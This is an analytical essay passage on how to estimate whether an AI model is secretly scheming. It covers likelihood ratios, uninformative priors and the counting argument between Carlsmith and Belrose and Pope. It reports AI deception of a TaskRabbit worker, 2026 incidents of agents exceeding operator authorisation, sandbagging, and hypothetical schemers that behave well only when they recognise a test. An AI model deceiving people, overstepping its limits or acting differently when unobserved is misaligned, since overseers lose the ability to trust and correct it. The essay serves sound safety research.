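A less invasive approach is to compare a model's behaviour across different incentives and levels of oversight, as *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recommends. If the model misbehaves only when it has something to gain and nobody seems to be watching, that is evidence for strategy over clumsiness, because clumsiness should show up in every condition. The comparison works only if the model doesn't recognise that the unwatched condition is part of the test.

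### Striking cases and real incidents

Much of the public case for scheming rests on memorable examples. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were impressed when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, and found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising.

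Summerfield and colleagues complain that scheming research relies on anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that assumes intentions. In one well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The researcher, not the model, had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser. A study of cheating at chess included unexpected moves in its definition of a hack, though these could simply have been bad moves.

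They also propose a control for the many experiments in which a model gets two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to allow itself to be shut down, and sometimes follows the wrong one. The control uses a harmless conflict, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. The model might waver just as much in this case. If it does, the likelihood ratio for a hidden goal, given the shutdown result, is close to 1.

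Summerfield and colleagues criticise the quality of the evidence but say plainly that they are not dismissing the risk. An anecdote shows that something can happen, but estimating a likelihood ratio also requires a count of the occasions on which it didn't happen and a comparison with harmless explanations. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), reached a similar judgement. It examined seven evaluations of strategic deception and rated four "weakly plausible", two "speculative" and one "weakly implausible", with an overall rating of "weakly plausible". Most of the studies had prompted or strongly guided the deception, so they left open whether it would arise from a model's own training.

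Behaviour in deployment avoids some of these problems because it takes place outside the test regime. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents exceeded what their operators had authorised. Such an incident is strong evidence against the hypothesis that an agent reliably keeps within its limits. Whether it is also evidence of a hidden goal depends on the alternative hypothesis. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned task is pursuing an aim its operators can see, by means they didn't allow. An incident favours scheming over this kind of overreach only if a schemer would be more likely to produce it, but schemers have more reason than most agents to avoid getting caught.

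The ratio would change if the agent took an action that served no purpose in its assigned task, pursued the same unexplained aim in unrelated tasks, or tried to conceal something when doing so did not help it finish its work. Each of these would be hard to explain as overreach. Investigators studying hidden goals should look for them and also report how many similar runs ended without trouble.

The incidents may matter more indirectly. If someone believes that the training which produces reckless agents also tends to produce hidden goals, then, as with the careless developer, the incidents should raise the probability she assigns to scheming, although they don't test that belief.

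An uneventful deployment is evidence against a hidden goal, though a large number of users can make that evidence look stronger than it is. If a schemer would act on one genuine opportunity in a thousand, then 1,000 such opportunities without incident favour alignment by about 2.7 to 1. Ordinary requests give a schemer nothing to gain, so even billions of them have a likelihood ratio of 1.

### A checklist

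1. State the hypothesis and its closest rival precisely enough that each gives a probability to every finding. For an AI incident, the closest rival is often overreach or incompetence rather than alignment.
2. Write down both probabilities for each finding, and where they come from. A detection rate without a false-alarm rate is half a ratio.
3. Ask whether a model with the hidden goal could recognise the situation and copy its rival. If it could, use a ratio of 1 unless someone has measured a different one.
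4. Multiply the ratios, counting results that would all fail for the same reason as one result.
5. Apply the product to the most different priors that informed people hold, and sort the hypothesis with the table.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | People with very different priors would now make the same decision | Open misalignment that shows up in half of all tests, after ten clean ones |
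| Weakly tested | The product clearly differs from 1, but the decision still depends on whose prior is used | A habit like those in AuditBench, after an audit that found nothing |
| Untestable for now | Nobody can show that the product differs from 1, though someone can name an instrument that might change this | Scheming by a model that recognises every test, when only its behaviour is available |

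## Trying an uninformative prior: indifference, Jeffreys and maximum entropy

When a hypothesis is untestable for now, the evaluator's answer will be roughly her prior. If she doesn't want that answer to rest on her own opinion, she might try an uninformative prior, which comes from a formal rule meant to add as little opinion as possible. Statisticians have several of these rules, and they often work well for quantities that data can measure. A hidden goal that doesn't change test results is a much harder case for all of them.

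### Indifference

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor one over another. For a die, the possibilities are clearly the six faces, so each gets a probability of one sixth. To apply the principle to an AI model, someone first has to decide what the possibilities are.

If they are "aligned" and "misaligned", the probability of misalignment is 50%. If the evaluator splits misalignment into open and concealed, each of the three possibilities gets a third and misalignment rises to 67%. If she lists a thousand goals the model might have, of which one is good, misalignment rises to 99.9%. She has learned nothing about the model along the way. (Whether training makes every goal on such a list equally likely is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

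To see how this affects an estimate of scheming, suppose all concealed misalignment is scheming, and the evaluator splits misalignment equally between open and concealed wherever her list doesn't already do so. She then runs the ten clean tests from the earlier example, where an openly misaligned model has a 50% chance of failing each one.

| Possibilities treated as equally likely | Misaligned, before tests | Scheming, before tests | Openly misaligned, after ten clean tests | Scheming, after ten clean tests |
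|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned; misaligned | 50% | 25% | 0.03% | 33% |
| Aligned; openly misaligned; scheming | 67% | 33% | 0.05% | 50% |
| A thousand goals, one of them good | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

All three lists lead to nearly the same conclusion about open misalignment but to very different conclusions about scheming, because the tests don't change the odds of scheming versus alignment.

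Under this rule, an evaluator can also raise the probability of misalignment by naming more ways to be misaligned, or lower it by naming more ways to be aligned (aligned and cautious, aligned and blunt). The evaluator could restrict the list to possibilities that are comparable in some important respect. But the result would then depend on the reasons for thinking them comparable, and the evaluator should state and defend those reasons.

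Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose she knows nothing about the rate at which a model fails on ordinary requests, and treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The probability that the rate is below 1% is then 1%. She could instead describe the model by its chance of getting through 100 requests without a failure. If she treats all values of that chance as equally likely, the probability that the failure rate is below 1% is 63%. She can calculate either description from the other, so she has no more reason to be indifferent over one than over the other.

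The classic example is Bertrand's paradox. In 1889, Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we join two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The answers differ because each method makes a different quantity uniform, so the probability is undefined until we specify which quantity that is.

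### Does radical uncertainty mean safety, or 50%?

In 2023, two well-known writers disagreed publicly over what to believe about AI when we know almost nothing. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of so radical a technology, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He calls "radical agnosticism" the correct response to predictions of existential risk and considers every specific scenario "pretty unlikely". He therefore sees catastrophe as one distant possibility among many and thinks we should go ahead with AI.

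The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. We could list a hundred things that might happen next, only one of which is the aliens killing everyone, but that wouldn't make the risk 1%. The items differ in how specific and how likely they are, and someone who thought of more possibilities could lower the figure further. Alexander says we should give 50% to a statement we are totally uncertain about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", and that anyone who prefers another number has to make a specific case for it.

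Cowen's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. If a hundred scenarios each have a probability of 1% and forty of them end in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 40%. To call catastrophe unlikely, he would need to know that few of the possible futures are bad, but he says nobody has that sort of knowledge.

This objection doesn't affect two of Cowen's other points. The first is that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future in which things hold together, so people who discuss the subject for long enough will tend to talk themselves into pessimism. This is a reason to discount some alarming arguments, but we can't tell from it how much to discount them. The second is his answer when asked whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing. He says that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the stable world of recent decades is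 ending anyway. That might be right, but it is a claim about the alternatives to building AI and wouldn't change the probability of catastrophe.

The 50% rule has the same weakness as the list of alien scenarios. At most one of the statements "this model is aligned", "this model is openly misaligned" and "this model is scheming" can be true, so an evaluator who gives each of them 50% has assigned a total probability of 150%. The rule seems harmless for bloxors because we don't understand the words and can't relate the statement to any other. But we understand "AI kills everyone" and know that it is one of many possible outcomes. Someone trying to be neutral could instead treat every number of survivors from zero to eight billion as equally likely, which would make the probability of extinction almost zero.

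Alexander doesn't base his own estimate on the rule. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% and says that forming a belief takes work. He doesn't think that appealing to base rates avoids this work. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, but by his count each of about a dozen more intelligent successor species in the human lineage wiped out its predecessor. Choosing between those two records requires an argument about which one AI resembles. He is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety, but total ignorance doesn't imply 50% either, unless something has already determined which two possibilities to treat as equally likely.

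### The Jeffreys prior

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, found a way to stop the answer from depending on how someone expresses a continuous quantity. His rule starts from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in the quantity of interest. For a parameter θ and data x, it is

I(θ) = −E[ d²/dθ² log p(x | θ) ]

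where E means the average over the data that θ would produce. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of I(θ), or, when there are several parameters, to the square root of the determinant of a matrix of such terms.

Take a single test that a model passes with probability θ, and let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Then

log p(x | θ) = x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ)

Differentiating twice gives −x/θ² − (1 − x)/(1 − θ)². The average value of x is θ, so after changing the sign we get

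I(θ) = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1 / ( θ(1 − θ) )

The prior is the square root of this, divided by π so that the total probability is one:

J(θ) = 1 / ( π √( θ(1 − θ) ) )

This density is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends. It is about five times as high at a pass rate of 99% as at 50%, because a small change in the pass rate is easier to detect near the ends.

Now suppose that someone prefers to work with φ, another way of expressing θ. By the chain rule,

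I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)²

and therefore √I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|. The last factor is exactly the one that converts any probability density from θ to φ. So applying the rule to θ and then converting gives the same prior as applying it to φ directly. In the earlier example, a uniform prior made the probability of a failure rate below 1% either 1% or 63%. The Jeffreys prior gives 6.4% whether the evaluator thinks in failures per request or in the chance of surviving 100 requests.

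The Jeffreys prior still depends on the test, because the Fisher information is an average over the results that the test could have produced. Suppose the evaluator records only whether the model gets through each batch of 100 requests without a failure. The Jeffreys rule then gives a 59% probability that the failure rate is below 1%, even though her opinions about the model needn't have changed. This dependence does little harm if she goes on to collect a lot of relevant data. After ten clean batches, her average estimate of the failure rate is 0.00049, compared with 0.00050 if she had recorded the same 1,000 requests one by one.

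### A thousand clean tests

After n tests with no failures, the posterior mean failure rate is 1/(n + 2) under a uniform prior and 0.5/(n + 1) under the Jeffreys prior. For 1,000 tests, the means are about 0.0010 and 0.0005. The two posteriors also differ in shape.

| After 1,000 clean tests | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| Rate that the true one is 95% likely to be below | 0.30% | 0.19% |
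| Chance that the next 1,000 tests are also clean | 50% | 71% |
| Probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 35% |

A twofold difference in the average failure rate may not matter much if the developer only needs to know that the model fails less than once in a hundred requests. It matters more if the safety requirement is less than one failure in ten thousand, because the two "uninformative" priors give probabilities of 9.5% and 35% that the model meets it.

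In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, reliability engineers Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out that safety-critical systems typically show few failures or none during assessment. They warn that a uniform or Jeffreys prior may then introduce "dangerously optimistic bias", because it adds assumptions that the assessor can't justify.

The last row of the table illustrates the concern. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and one that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance. A clean record therefore favours the safer system by only about 2.5 to 1. Much of the 35% comes from the Jeffreys prior concentrating probability near a failure rate of zero, which no observation supports. Zhao and colleagues prefer conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor specifies only the parts of a prior they can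 defend and uses the worst case for the rest.

These calculations also assume that the system will face the same mix of demands in use as in testing. Zhao and colleagues call changes in that mix a major challenge for any argument from field testing. For a schemer that recognises tests, 0.0005 would be a reasonable estimate of how often it fails them, but would have no bearing on how it acts when it has a real opportunity.

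#### Too many categories

The Jeffreys prior makes the units irrelevant, but its results still depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. In a talk on objective priors, Berger (2025) gives an example with 1,000 categories and three observations, two of which fall in the same category. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an observation to each category. These 500 imaginary observations outweigh the three real ones, so the category with two real observations gets a probability of only 0.005.

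If we merge the other 999 categories into one called "everything else", the same rule gives the favoured category (2 + 0.5)/(3 + 1), or 62.5%. An analyst sorting AI incidents by cause could get either figure from the same three reports, depending on how many causes she lists.

### When the data do not depend on the parameter

The Jeffreys prior for a failure rate works because test results depend on the failure rate. To see what happens with a hidden goal, let h be the share of genuine opportunities at which the model would act on one. A model with h = 0 never would, and a model with h = 1 always would. Suppose that the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. Then

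p(x | h) = p(x) for every value of h

The logarithm of p(x) doesn't change as h changes, so its derivatives with respect to h are zero, and I(h) = 0 everywhere. The Jeffreys rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of I(h), so it assigns zero density to every value of h. The rule therefore yields no prior, because a density that is zero everywhere can't be rescaled to integrate to one.

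Jeffreys' rule gives no prior for either parameter if we apply it jointly to h and the failure rate f, which the tests do measure, even though it works for f alone. The information matrix for f and h has I(f) in one corner and zeros everywhere else, so its determinant is I(f) × 0 = 0.

Statisticians encounter this in ordinary experiments. *Singular prior distributions and ill-conditioning in Bayesian D-optimal design* (2015) considers a curve with a slope and a midpoint, such as one relating the dose of a drug to the chance of a response. If the slope is zero, every dose has the same effect and the data can't be used to estimate the midpoint. The determinant is then zero no matter which doses the experimenter chooses or how many.

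An evaluator might instead try a flat prior over an unlimited scale, such as the strength of a hidden goal from zero to infinity. Such a prior is improper, meaning its total is infinite. Statisticians often use improper priors because informative data can turn them into a proper posterior, but data can't do this for an unidentified parameter. Sosa and colleagues describe a result showing that the posterior for all the parameters is proper only if the prior for the unidentified part, given the identified part, was already proper.

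#### Reference priors

In the 1970s, the Spanish statistician José Bernardo proposed a more general rule, which covers problems where the Fisher information doesn't exist. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, made it precise. The idea is to choose the prior that leaves the most to learn. If someone's prior is q, the information she can expect from an experiment is

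I{q} = ∫∫ p(x | h) q(h) log( p(h | x) / q(h) ) dx dh

The expected information from an experiment is the average distance between the posterior and the prior. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) explains that if the experiment were repeated endlessly, the parameter would become exactly known in the limit, so the expected information would measure what was missing from the prior. The reference prior maximizes this missing information. For a single parameter under the usual regularity conditions, it is the same as the Jeffreys prior.

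For the hidden goal, the data leave the posterior equal to the prior. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 1, so I{q} = 0 for every prior q and any number of repetitions. A prior that puts nearly all its probability close to h = 0 scores the same as a uniform prior or one concentrated on the worst case.

Berger and colleagues define the best prior as one that no other prior outscores in the limit. All the scores here are zero, so every proper prior with a continuous, positive density meets the definition.

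Their formula for calculating a reference prior shows the same thing. The user starts with an arbitrary prior, works out the posteriors it would produce from many repetitions, and combines them by averaging their logarithms. Normally the starting prior has no effect on the result, so the user can pick whichever makes the algebra easiest. But if the data don't depend on h, every posterior equals the starting prior, and so does the result. An evaluator who puts in a 1% chance that h is above one half gets 1% back. The theorem behind the formula rules out this misuse, because it requires that unlimited data would reveal the parameter.

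### Taking the limit of weaker and weaker tests

Jeffreys' rule fails when a test has no sensitivity to h, but it works when the test has even slight sensitivity. The evaluator could try to repair the rule by finding the Jeffreys prior for a slightly sensitive test and taking its limit as the sensitivity shrinks to zero.

Imagine a detector that examines the model and raises an alarm with probability p = f + e·h, where f is now its false-alarm rate, somewhere between 0 and 1, and e is its sensitivity. From the earlier result for a pass rate, together with the chain rule,

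√I(h) = e / √( p(1 − p) )

The factor e disappears when we scale the total to one. As e shrinks, p approaches f for every value of h, so the remaining expression becomes constant and the limit is a uniform prior on h. This looks encouraging, since the limit exists and doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate.

But another imaginary detector might respond differently. Suppose that it raises an extra alarm only when two independent signs appear together, each with a probability proportional to h. The chance of an alarm is then f + e·h², and

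√I(h) = 2·e·h / √( p(1 − p) )

The limit is now proportional to h, and the prior density is 2h. Detectors with no false alarms behave differently again, because p then goes to zero along with e.

| Chance of an alarm | Limiting density of h | Probability that h is above one half |
|---|---|---|
| f + e·h | 1 | 50% |
| f + e·h² | 2h | 75% |
| e·h (no false alarms) | 1 / (2√h) | 29% |
| e·h² (no false alarms) | 1 | 50% |

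None of these detectors has to exist, and in the limit none would detect anything. But depending on which one we choose, the probability that the model would take most opportunities to act on a hidden goal ranges from 29% to 75%.

The choice of imaginary test can set the prior probability that h is above one half to any value between 0 and 1. Let the chance of an alarm be f + e·g(h), with f again between 0 and 1, where g is any smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 as h does. The same steps give a limiting density equal to the slope of g, so the prior probability that h is below some value c is g(c). A g that reaches 0.99 at one half gives a 1% probability that h is above one half, and a g that has reached only 0.01 there gives 99%. Every smooth prior is the limit for some imaginary test, so choosing the test amounts to choosing the prior.

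If researchers were building a real detector and knew roughly how its alarms would depend on h, the Jeffreys prior for that detector would be a sensible starting point for analysing its results. The prior would still be specific to that detector, and the evaluator would have no reason to use it before the detector produced data.

#### Using a prior by convention

Many statisticians who use these rules don't claim that the resulting priors represent ignorance. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, trace how Jeffreys moved from that view towards the idea that people should choose priors by convention. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) similarly accepts that everyone could fall back on reference priors when prior information is missing, provided nobody takes them to represent ignorance. In a published conversation with Irony and Singpurwalla,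 Bernardo declined to call users of such priors dishonest, but said that too often these users aren't precisely aware of the implications.

A conventional prior can also be useful when estimating whether a model has a hidden goal. If every developer started from 50%, readers could compare the strength of their evidence without first separating it from their prior opinions. Anyone with a different prior could convert the figures using the likelihood ratios. But a figure of 50% after a year of testing looks like a finding, when it may only be the starting prior, unchanged by the tests. Berger defends formal objective methods but advises more caution with casual ones, and that caution applies especially to picking 50% because it sounds neutral.

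### Maximum entropy and symmetry

Maximum entropy, which the American physicist Edwin Jaynes championed, allows someone to use what she does know. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −( p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one of them is 1. Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with the known facts.

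If the only known fact is that the probabilities add up to one, maximizing entropy gives equal probabilities, as the principle of indifference does. Reference priors also give equal probabilities for a finite list of hypotheses that unlimited data could distinguish. They maximize the missing information, which in this case is the entropy of the prior, because unlimited data would eventually identify the true hypothesis.

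Suppose that the evaluator has good grounds for putting misalignment at 40% but can't say how much of it is scheming. With the three possibilities used before, maximum entropy gives 60% to aligned, 20% to openly misaligned and 20% to scheming. After ten clean tests, the probability of scheming is 25%. She might instead distinguish schemers that want power for themselves from schemers that want it for other AIs. Maximum entropy then gives 13.3% to each of the three kinds of misalignment, so scheming starts at 26.7% and rises to 31% after the same tests. Fixing misalignment at 40% keeps its prior probability the same under both lists, which indifference alone could not do, but maximum entropy still divides that 40% according to the kinds of misalignment she lists.

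For a continuous quantity, entropy depends on how the quantity is expressed. The usual correction replaces log p(h) with log( p(h)/m(h) ), where m is a baseline distribution. With no other constraints, the distribution with the highest entropy is m itself. The evaluator would therefore have to choose a baseline for h first, and the method would return that baseline as her prior.

Jaynes's other proposal was transformation groups, with which he tried to derive the baseline from symmetry. If a change to a problem leaves a person's knowledge the same, the prior should keep the same form. Suppose two people know nothing about the size of a positive quantity θ, and one works in metres while the other works in feet. They are equally ignorant, so they should use the same formula for the prior. The density that satisfies this for every choice of unit is proportional to 1/θ, which gives each doubling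 of θ equal weight. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) reports that Jeffreys attributed the same prior, which is uniform on the logarithm of θ, to Laplace.

In 1973, Jaynes used such an argument on Bertrand's paradox. He imagined someone throwing straws at a circle from too far away to control exactly where they landed. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't change if the circle is slightly larger or a little to the left. Of the three answers, only 1/2 passes this test. The symmetry comes from the way the straws are thrown, not from the phrase "random chord". If the chord instead joined two points on the circumference chosen by spinning a pointer twice, the correct answer would be 1/3.

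A similar argument for giving scheming a 50% probability would need some change that turns an aligned model into a schemer without altering anything the evaluator knows about it. Swapping the two labels doesn't meet this condition, because she knows that developers train models to be aligned and that a schemer has to understand its situation and plan ahead. These facts may favour either hypothesis, but they don't apply equally to both.

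Some AI cases have a symmetry, usually because an experimenter created it. In AuditBench, each of the 14 planted behaviours appears in four of the 56 models, so an auditor who receives a random model should give each behaviour a probability of 1 in 14. If the auditors in the sandbagging game were told that two of the five models were sandbagging, and the labels had been shuffled, they should start at 40% for each model. In both examples, the experiment's design determines the possibilities and their probabilities.

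Ordinary training supplies a weaker symmetry. Suppose a developer runs the same training process five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its data. Before examining the results, the evaluator has no reason to suspect one model more than another, so she should give all five the same probability of scheming. But the symmetry doesn't determine whether that probability is 1% or 50%, which depends on what the training process tends to produce.

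## Counting the goals that training could produce

The counting argument is one way to judge what a training process tends to produce, by counting the possible results. A wide range of goals would give a capable model a reason to behave well in training so that it could gain power later, but only a few would make it behave equally well without such a plan. So most models that could do well in training are schemers, and a model that has done well is probably one of them. Carlsmith thinks that some version of this argument lies behind most other arguments for expecting scheming, so its faults also matter to anyone who relies on those.

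### The premises

Carlsmith applies the argument to a model that already pursues goals, understands its own situation and scores well in training. Training here means gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to improve its score. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal in order to score well.
2. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal.
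3. So there are more possible high-scoring schemers than possible high-scoring non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The model trained to collect gold coins could earn a high score without scheming if its goal were to get the coins, something that nearly always comes with them (such as shiny round objects), or the score itself. A schemer's goal could be to maximize paperclips, staples, or happiness over all of future time, and with any of these goals it would collect coins for now.

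The second step holds only if scheming is a good strategy for the model. In the usual account, the schemer scores well so that training doesn't change its goal. Carlsmith doubts that this would work reliably, partly because of an objection from Katja Grace. Once a model is scheming, a desire for paperclips and a desire for staples produce the same behaviour in training, so the score doesn't keep the goal fixed and it might drift from one to the other. Schemers' goals are so numerous because their content doesn't affect the score, but this also makes them hard to protect. A model that expects its goal to drift has less reason to scheme. Some other motives for scheming would survive drift, such as wanting AIs in general to gain power, but they require more specific goals and so reduce the number of goals that lead to scheming.

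The word "more" is also imprecise in the third step. The space of possible goals seems to be infinite, so comparing two parts of it requires a measure, a rule for how much each part counts. Carlsmith notes that a real computer can hold only finitely many settings of a network's parameters, so those settings could literally be counted. But a count of parameter settings need not match a count of goals.

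### Strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith calls the inference from the third step to the fourth the strict counting argument. It works if training is equally likely to produce each of the high-scoring models, or if we know so little about training that we have to treat them as equally likely. He relies on neither assumption, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might lead training to favour one whole class over the other.

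Counting arguments often go wrong by ignoring selection. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories still build cars. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI with the creationist argument that a random search could not have found useful proteins because they are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Neither evolution nor gradient descent is a random search.

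To illustrate the power of selection, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind. If each training step can at least halve the space of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run might involve more than a million. But the steps help only if they favour non-schemers. The counting argument compares only models that score highly, so it already accounts for selection for high scores. If schemers score exactly as well as other models, that selection does not favour other models over them, however many steps training takes. Carlsmith hopes that schemers would score slightly worse because they have to spend effort working out when to behave.

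The version that moves Carlsmith is the one he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone has a strong account of why training would avoid it. This argument still depends on many separate goals leading to scheming. A model might play along with training because it wants the staff who built it to get a raise, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that one goal much weight merely because nobody has ruled it out.

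Carlsmith describes the hazy argument as unprincipled, and suspects he may find it persuasive partly because people around him take scheming seriously. The argument also doesn't produce a number, so someone who accepts it could put the probability of scheming at 5% or 60%. Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 25% rests partly on other considerations.

### The same argument about memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network overfits when it fits its training examples, for instance by memorising them, but does badly on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. According to the parallel argument, there are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so we should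 expect training to produce networks that overfit.

In 2022, Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign answers to questions has about 430 million digits. Training covered only 992 questions. The number of assignments that are correct for all 992 still has about 430 million digits. One of these chosen at random would answer about one new question in 20,000 correctly, but the real network generalised to questions it hadn't seen.

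Networks can represent the bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data. Their parameters also tended to be close to those of the networks that ordinary training finds. In one comparison, the ordinarily trained network reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, while the bad networks near it all stayed below 53%, with chance at 50%.

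This defeats any argument that treats every function fitting the training data as equally likely. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives different probabilities depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. They think the hazy version relies on this principle too, and has the added fault of counting "ways" that nobody has defined. They see almost no other reason to expect scheming, and put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less.

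#### Are there goals to count?

A defender of the counting argument might accept indifference about goals but not about functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to the most fundamental facts, the ones that explain the rest. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, we could apply the principle to goals without applying it to behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would fail.

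Belrose and Pope also argue against the idea that a model has a goal separate from its behaviour, stored in something like a slot whose contents could be swapped without changing the rest of the model. They expect training to produce a collection of habits that different situations trigger, which people may or may not find useful to summarise as a goal. A general-purpose goal slot would be inefficient, because the model would have to keep information and skills that its actual tasks never use.

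Even a model with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in the way the argument requires. In one thought experiment, a hospital system generates many plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit quirks in the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing administrators into cancelling surgery.

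This makes it less likely that a model will have the kind of goal that Carlsmith assumes. He estimates the probability of scheming given a model that pursues goals, so the objection mostly affects how often his estimate applies. It also doesn't rule out the hypothesis. Belrose and Pope accept that two goals differ only if they would lead to different behaviour in some possible situation, and a schemer meets that condition because it would behave differently given a good chance to seize power. Someone who prefers to discuss only behaviour can still ask how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well until it gets such a chance.

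They argue that training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to encounter, and compare this with evolution. Frogs evolved to snap at flies without it ever being settled whether they are "really" aiming at flies or at small black dots, because the two usually coincide in a frog's world. This is reassuring as long as deployment resembles training, but scheming is a worry about situations that training doesn't include.

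In a comment below the essay, Belrose explained that the passage on goals was a fallback argument for readers who still accept some form of indifference, and that she and Pope didn't mean to deny that goals will describe some AIs well. Carlsmith replied that ordinary explanations of human action treat goals as real enough. If someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there, that desire helps explain the purchase. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis about a model that had goals only in a looser sense.

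### A thousand Chinese restaurants

Carlsmith's main answer to the overfitting parallel is an example in which a man called Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday. Bob's town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith thinks the probability that Bob ate Chinese food should be "hefty", even though nobody supposes Bob picked a restaurant at random.

If every restaurant is equally likely, the probability is 1,000/1,101, or 91%. If every cuisine is equally likely, it's 33%. Giving equal weight to these two accounts of how Bob chooses results in 62%. In his original report, Carlsmith used a similar example against the strict argument, because not knowing which cuisine Bob likes inclines us to treat cuisines as equally likely. His two uses of the example are compatible, because the number of restaurants should affect the estimate, but less than a straight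 count would.

Carlsmith then supposes that Bob also went out for fun last week, in a town with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting venues would have wrongly suggested that Bob probably went to the cinema, just as counting functions gives the wrong answer about overfitting. Carlsmith isn't sure that this mistake should much change our view of where Bob ate.

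Seeing Bob play golf should somewhat lower our estimate that he ate Chinese food if we think he chooses activities and meals in the same way. He had a 9% chance of playing golf if he picks among all venues and a 33% chance if he first picks a type. The observation therefore lowers the probability that he picks among all venues from 50% to 21%, and the probability that he ate Chinese food from 62% to 46%. If his choice of activity is unrelated to his choice of meal, the probability that he ate Chinese food stays at 62%. The overfitting result likewise counts against the scheming argument only to the extent that the same feature of training governs both overfitting and scheming.

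So Belrose and Pope need to identify that feature. Carlsmith says it must be something that training favours and that networks which generalise have but schemers lack. Consistency between training and new situations doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both and changes only its behaviour. Belrose and Pope suggest some candidates but don't develop them. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This tendency may well make schemers rarer. But the small language model that Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned did learn to switch its behaviour in response to a cue, so the tendency isn't strong enough to prevent such switching when training rewards it.

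The history of overfitting provides another reply. People who trained early networks often saw them overfit, and they developed remedies such as stopping training early and penalising large parameters. Someone who didn't know these remedies would have had good reason to expect overfitting. The remedies only partly explain why networks generalise, since large networks often generalise well without them. But researchers could improve the remedies because they could detect overfitting by testing a network on fresh examples. A schemer would also do well on fresh examples, so researchers couldn't use the same test to find out whether a remedy for scheming had worked.

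#### From 25% to 0.1%

A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, so moving from the first to the second takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to 1 against scheming. Showing that an argument for scheming is bad returns someone to whatever she would have believed without the argument, so it doesn't provide that evidence.

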